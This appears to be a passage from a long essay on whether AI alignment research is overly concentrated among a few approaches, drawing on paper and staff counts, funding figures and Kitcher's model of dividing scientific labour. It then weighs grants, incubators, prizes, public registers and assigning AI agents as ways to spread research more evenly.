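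That credit would be hard to award fairly, because anyone can claim to have refrained from something. One reader suggested publishing a hash of each idea, a short code that reveals nothing now but can later prove what the author wrote. This would amount to a priority rule for unpublished ideas. Someone who had considered doing this replied that proving the idea was good would take a lot of writing, and perhaps experiments, which is too much effort for something one has decided not to pursue. Credit for choosing a neglected approach should be easier to arrange, since that choice at least produces some work people can look at.

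A field that relies on credit may still need people with a mission. In *Can economic approaches to science do away with epistemic virtue?*, Uygun Tunc and Pritchard argue that the rules for giving credit don't reliably serve science unless a significant share of scientists care about the truth for its own sake, because somebody has to set up, maintain and reform those rules. They point to the many published findings that other scientists could not replicate, which came out of the same competition for credit that philosophers had used to explain the success of science.

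In their view, scientists who care about truth and scientists who care about credit behave alike when a field has reliable methods and plenty of resources, but differently when standards are weak or jobs are scarce. In those conditions, a scientist who wants only credit will cut corners where reviewers don't check, while one who cares mainly about truth will suspend judgement or work on better methods. Alignment research is young and has few settled standards, so the difference should matter more there than in most fields.

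Caring about truth does not determine which approach a person works on. Uygun Tunc and Pritchard describe an ideal scientist whose incentives do not affect how she chooses her methods, interprets her results or decides what to publish, but they allow that incentives may explain which topic she researches.

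## Judging whether alignment research is too concentrated, and ways to spread it

Several people have tried to count how alignment researchers are divided among approaches. The largest recent count, Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026), used a language model to sort 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,182 on AI safety. Of these, 35 per cent were about interpretability, 19 per cent about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 18 per cent about training models to behave as intended. The other 16 topics made up the remaining 28 per cent, with only two papers on control.

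Agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideas such as goals and agency, fell from 17.6 per cent of the safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025. Those percentages work out to six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025. The share fell because the total number of safety papers grew 38-fold, from only 34 in 2020, and almost none of the new ones were on this topic.

Silva left out workshop papers and used a narrow definition of safety. Of 1,882 papers that an earlier study had labelled as safety, only 27 per cent met this definition. Most of the rest dealt with reliability or with machine learning in general.

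The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* also covers forum posts and shows a more even spread of work. It sorts a year's work into more than 70 research agendas. A tally of its listings puts about a quarter of the work in interpretability, slightly less in evaluations, and about 8 per cent in theory, though some work appears under several agendas. The reviewers admit that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone can already write a paper about.

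Counting people is harder. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that about 620 people worked full-time at 68 technical AI safety organisations in September 2025. It put each organisation in a single category, so all 40 people it counted at Anthropic are under interpretability. About a third of the total is under "miscellaneous". Critics replied that many people work on safety at universities and other places that don't call themselves safety organisations. The shallow review estimates that more than 500 people, mostly at the big companies, work on iterative alignment, its term for adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on better outputs. If that is right, the count of 620 leaves out most of the people working on what may be the field's largest approach.

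*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39 per cent were about making better use of human feedback, though the figures are now old.

| Approach | Conference papers, 2020–2025 | Papers and posts, year to November 2025 | Staff, September 2025 | Company papers, 2022 to mid-2024 |
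|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 35% | 26% | 20% | 24% |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | 25% | 24% | 16% | 11% |
| Control | 0.1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Theory | 2% | 8% | 2% | No separate figure |

The categories match only roughly, but interpretability makes up at least a fifth of the field in every column. Theory has its largest share in the column that includes forum posts, so counting only conference papers would make it look more neglected than it is.

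Funding is another measure of concentration. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $409 million in 2025, roughly 70 per cent of the total from the listed funders. Its share should be nearer 55 per cent in 2026, mainly because other funders are growing. These figures are rough, count some money twice, and include policy work and training as well as research.

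Outsiders know much less about which approaches got the money. Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site that uses an AI model to check its claims, repeats a LessWrong estimate that 68 per cent of Open Philanthropy's $28 million in technical safety grants in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. Coefficient has since given more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which the staff count lists as a control organisation with ten people. Control therefore looks rather popular judging by grants, even though very few conference papers are about it.

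About 125 alignment researchers answered a survey in 2024, and they generally did not think that current research covered the plausible approaches well, according to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. Yet they were most excited about evaluations and interpretability, and least excited about theory. Kitcher's X-ray chemists would probably answer the same way, since they can all see that the models are neglected and still prefer the X-rays. AE Studio is a software company that pursues neglected approaches, so it has a stake in the finding that coverage is poor. It recruited respondents through two forums, which probably missed many of the academics who write the conference papers.

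### Wentworth's complaint and Soares's

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued at the end of 2024 that the field is like the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there. He thinks people choose problems they can make progress on and mostly avoid the ones that make alignment hard. Progress then attracts money and newcomers, who learn to work on the same kinds of problems.

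Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has complained of almost the opposite. In his experience, each newcomer who is able to lead research starts a new direction. Wentworth's arrival, for example, didn't really speed up the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, who weren't speeding each other up either. Soares thinks good assistants might make one of these people about twice as fast. He had tried and failed to get several research leaders to work on the same direction.

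Soares considers this healthy in a young field, but he worries about the time it takes. In his simplest model, every direction would succeed after 30 years, so adding more directions doesn't produce an answer any sooner. But if a direction takes between 20 and 40 years, with every length equally likely, one direction takes 30 years on average, the fastest of four takes 24, and the fastest of nine takes 22. Each added direction saves less time than the one before, and the answer never arrives in under 20 years.

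Both complaints could be right, because they are mostly about different people. Soares was describing a handful of people with their own research programmes, whereas the conference counts largely cover people who joined existing ones. If both are right, the problem is worse than either complaint suggests. Soares implies that a few people can take an approach nearly as far as it will go. If so, most of the people crowded under Wentworth's streetlamp add little there. But moving them would help only if they could work on something else, and Soares thinks that people who can find a promising new direction are rare.

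Wentworth's argument depends on the popular approaches being unlikely to solve the problem. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes the more favourable view that models have become better aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Wentworth could reply that these measures, like the popular approaches, focus on what is easy to study, since they cover behaviour that people already know how to test. Silva found that 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated metrics and about 1 per cent studied people. If those metrics are misleading, many apparently separate approaches could fail for the same reason.

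### Why a head count cannot show herding

A head count can prove little, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that 592 of 600 people work on approach A and the other 8 work on approach B. The chance of success has a ceiling of 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, and the two cannot both succeed. The table uses Kitcher's simpler return function, in which k sets how quickly an approach's chance of success rises as people join.

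| k | Best number on A | Best number on B | Chance of an answer at the best split | Chance with 592 on A and 8 on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 304 | 296 | 0.600 | 0.580 |
| 0.02 | 340 | 260 | 0.599 | 0.515 |
| 0.005 | 461 | 139 | 0.500 | 0.478 |
| 0.002 | 600 | 0 | 0.349 | 0.349 |

When k is 0.2, the 592 people on A are nearly twice as many as there should be, but the community loses only two percentage points, because the eight people on B are enough to bring it to 80 per cent of its ceiling. When k is 0.02, the same eight people bring B to only 15 per cent of its ceiling, and the community loses more than eight points. When k is 0.002, everyone should be on A, including the eight people now on B.

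So we learn rather little from the share of a field working on its favourite approach. The number of people on the neglected approach and how much a group of that size can do matter more. By the staff count, agent foundations had about eight people in 2025. That may be plenty or far too few, and nobody has measured k for alignment research.

Even the number of people working on a topic is often a guess. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* estimates that between 2 and 20 people work full-time on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. If k is 0.2, the next person to join would add about 37 times as much to a group of 2 as to a group of 20, so the estimate is little help to someone deciding whether to join.

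Many of the categories also aren't rivals. Red-teaming finds faults in a model and alignment training tries to remove them, so progress in one can make the other more useful, an effect Kitcher's formula leaves out. Other categories group together varied work. The shallow review lists 14 agendas under interpretability, from reverse-engineering a whole network to detecting lies, and some could succeed even if the others failed.

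Herding is therefore plausible but unproven. The best evidence for it is probably that researchers think the field has neglected plausible approaches, and that very few people work on some of them. The large share of researchers working on interpretability is weaker evidence, because that share could be the right one.

### Causes other than credit

Even if alignment research is too concentrated, its credit system may not be the cause. Companies employ many of the researchers, and Delaney and colleagues identified three reasons for a company to pay for safety research: it can improve the company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback does the third very well, since it makes chatbots more helpful, so a company might put hundreds of people on it even if nobody got credit for being first.

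Delaney and colleagues also named three approaches on which companies had published little and which they seemed unlikely to gain much reason to fund:

- building simple examples of misaligned models in order to study them
- making interactions among AI systems safe
- designing systems that are safe from the start

They based their forecast on incentives alone, leaving out unpublished research and the values of the people running the companies. It has been only partly correct. Google DeepMind later joined Schmidt Sciences and others in offering up to $10 million for research on interactions among AI systems. The call closed in August 2026, and Manifund had seen no awards by November.

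Researchers might also choose an approach because it is tractable. This can be a good reason, since another person's work makes a difference on a tractable approach. But an approach may also produce easy results without bringing anyone much closer to solving alignment. AE Studio suspects that researchers like evaluations and interpretability because progress there is more tangible, measurable and prestigious in the short term. Prestige is a form of credit, so the causes overlap, but a researcher can earn this prestige by making visible progress on a crowded approach, without being first at anything important.

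Mentors can make a field too concentrated even when it starts with the right split. Only about 40 per cent of the alignment researchers in the survey had been in the field for two years or more, and newcomers often start on whatever their mentors work on. Suppose the right split is 40 people on approach A and 4 on approach B, and each person trains two students who stay on the same approach. The field then has 120 people on A and 12 on B. The ratio is unchanged, but in Kitcher's simpler formula A should lead B by a fixed number of people, whatever the size of the field. That number is 36 here, so the best split is now 84 and 48.

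A dominant funder can have a similar effect. If a single funder provides more than half the money, its opinion of B largely determines how many people can afford to work on it, whereas one of many independent funders would make little difference by underrating B. Researchers who know this may describe their work in terms the funder likes, which would make the field look more concentrated than it is.

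If companies, mentors or funders are the main cause of the concentration, giving more credit for being first won't do much to reduce it. Even if someone on a company's training team would get sole credit for a discovery in agent foundations, she can't easily move there, because she would have to find somebody to pay her.

### Paying for neglected approaches

Funders can change that directly. Under undivided credit, a researcher who leaves a crowd on A to work alone on B gives up most of her chance of being on the approach that succeeds. If a funder pays her a salary to work on B whether or not it succeeds, she doesn't need to be as confident in it. The salary rewards her for leaving the crowd and reduces the risk that she runs out of money before a difficult approach produces anything.

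The largest recent programme open to many disciplines was the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The project had £27 million from governments, companies and charities, an average of about £450,000 per award. It paid economists to study incentives for AI systems and physicists to work on more predictable training methods. It also funded LawZero, a non-profit building a system meant to be safe by design. Safety by design was one of the three gaps that Delaney and colleagues had identified.

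The Alignment Project brought in people from other fields but did not announce a separate share of the money for neglected approaches. Reviewers judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team. The innovation criterion should help an unusual idea, but the feasibility criterion may count against one that nobody has tried.

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* groups its questions by discipline and says that the more detailed sections are not necessarily more important, since much of the difference in detail reflects what AISI and its collaborators had already worked on. UK AISI said in an earlier announcement that many of the questions were about scalable oversight and debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a judge. An applicant from outside the field might still take the detail as a sign of importance.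 It is also easier to propose a project on a question that someone has already broken into parts.

The other difficulty is sustaining the funding. UK AISI first promised another round for summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely that year, though other academic grants should follow. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* invited proposals in four "underexplored areas", then changed its focus and warned that it would fund only a few exceptional projects in its next round. An economist can return to economics after a one-year grant, but someone who has given up a place on a popular approach may have more trouble getting it back, and will reasonably ask how long the new funding will last.

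Smaller funds can target narrower topics, such as corrigibility, the property of accepting correction or shutdown. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* lists 6 research agendas that address corrigibility, compared with 24 that address the difficulty of specifying human values. The Corrigibility Research Fund awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round, according to Manifund. The number of applicants suggests that a lack of money was keeping at least some people from working on the subject. But eight small grants may do little if the approach needs a critical mass of researchers, and the fund's managers have to be right that corrigibility is worth the effort.

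A funder can also support unusual work without deciding in advance which approaches are neglected. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, from which they can approve quick grants. If each person independently has a 5 per cent chance of liking an odd proposal, the chance that at least one of them likes it is about 87 per cent, whereas a committee that needed a majority would almost certainly turn it down. Bad proposals also benefit, because one enthusiast can fund something that the other 39 would reject. The benefit to unusual work is smaller if the 40 people know each other and think alike.

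AE Studio looks for neglected ideas itself and lends engineers to theorists who could use them. The shallow review lists three outputs from this work for the year to November 2025, but a commenter who seemed to speak for the company objected that the titles were invented, although the links were correct, so the list is a poor record of what the company achieved. The division of labour is sensible, because a theorist with an unusual idea may not be able to build a prototype, and engineers can move between ideas more easily than theorists can.

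### Starting new approaches

Grants for neglected approaches only work if the approaches already exist. An incubator tries to produce new ones, which matters if Soares is right that people with original directions are the scarce resource. In 2022 Conjecture, an alignment company, ran an incubator called Refine for people with unorthodox ideas about alignment theory. Adam Shimi, who led it, hoped it would produce approaches unlike the existing ones. After one cohort, he announced that he had no plans for another. One participant, Tamsin Leake, later founded Orthogonal, an agent foundations organisation that *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists with one full-time researcher.

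One cohort is too few to judge the idea. Incubators of this kind can be expected to fail most of the time, because most new directions in a difficult field lead nowhere and a few months is too short to find out which ones. If one person in 20 eventually started a good direction, a cohort of five would produce none about three quarters of the time. So a funder who closed the programme after one disappointing cohort would usually be closing one that worked as well as anyone could expect.

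Newer programmes have much more money, but they mainly fund new organisations. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million and publishes a list of initiatives it wants to fund. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, runs a five-day programme in San Francisco and offers up to $200,000 to participants whose pitch it backs. Such programmes help approaches reach critical mass, since a founder can hire a whole group at once. But they will produce new approaches only if they back founders whose ideas aren't already on any funder's list.

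### Prizes and public records

A prize rewards work after someone has done it, so the judges don't have to guess which approach will succeed. It could restore some of the individual reward lost where credit is diffuse. But a large prize for solving alignment by any method would not by itself spread researchers out. In Kitcher's lottery, doubling the prize doubles the expected reward from both approaches, so nobody already in the field has a new reason to switch and the split stays the same. The larger prize may still bring more people into the field.

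A prize has to favour neglected approaches to draw researchers to them, as in Kleinberg and Oren's proposal to give some questions extra credit. The Corrigibility Research Fund does this on a small scale and had paid out $75,000 for existing work by the end of September 2026. Its prizes can go to people who would never have applied for a grant. They don't help anyone who needs a salary while doing the work, so they probably suit academics and hobbyists better than a researcher who would have to leave her job.

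Besides changing the size of the reward, the field could keep better records of who did what. Prizes depend on knowing this, and credit is diffuse partly because records are missing. Giving a forum post a fixed version, a permanent date and a standard citation would take little effort. It would help a researcher prove that she was first, and give universities something to count when she applies for a job. But it would also encourage people to post half-finished notes to stake a claim, as one researcher warned during the argument over refusal.

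Records of current work would also help by showing researchers which approaches are crowded, since people who underestimate how many others are working on an approach are more likely to join them. All proposals on Manifund's funding site are public, so anyone can see what applicants hope to work on before they publish results. Grant databases are less complete. Coefficient's public list omitted both the Redwood grant and a $160 million grant, about two and a half times the total the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round for 2026.

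The shallow review is the closest thing the field has to a register of approaches. It keeps a "graveyard" of agendas that are no longer active, which could save someone from repeating a dead end, and its makers are considering updating it continuously instead of annually. But they spent only about two hours on each entry, and the AE Studio entry contains mistakes. A researcher who trusts a wrong entry may join a crowded approach because she thinks few people work on it. Even an accurate register is unlikely to make her leave a crowded approach if she gets full credit for staying.

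### Assigning people and AI agents

Research leads in companies and institutes can move several people at once, like Kitcher's laboratory heads. A lead with 20 people can put 11 on A and 9 on B without waiting for anyone to find B attractive. This deals with both critical mass and undivided credit, provided that the lead protects the people on B when they have fewer results to show. The structural genomics consortia also spread their work deliberately, but their funders paid them to, whereas an AI company has its own reasons to prefer some approaches.

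AI agents remove part of the problem, because a lead can assign them to an unpopular approach without damaging anyone's career. A few people with many agents might also be able to bring an approach close to its ceiling. If so, the first row of the table for 600 people applies, and a field can be very lopsided without losing much. Funders would then need to make sure that minority approaches get enough computing power. The Alignment Project offered its grantees computing power as well as money, and Nvidia has promised $250 million worth over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

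Twenty copies of a model achieve less than 20 independent researchers, however, if they tend to have the same ideas. Suppose every three agents achieve only as much as one independent researcher. The split of 11 and 9 then gives a chance of about 0.40 instead of 0.695, and the best split becomes 14 and 6, because the smaller effective workforce has less to spare for B. Using different models, or giving the agents different starting points, might recover some of the loss.

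The lead also has to decide which approaches deserve agents at all. If she and leads at other organisations ask the same model how promising each approach is, they may get the same answers and divide their agents the same way. Each organisation could then be spreading its work over several approaches while the field still neglected any approach the model underrated.
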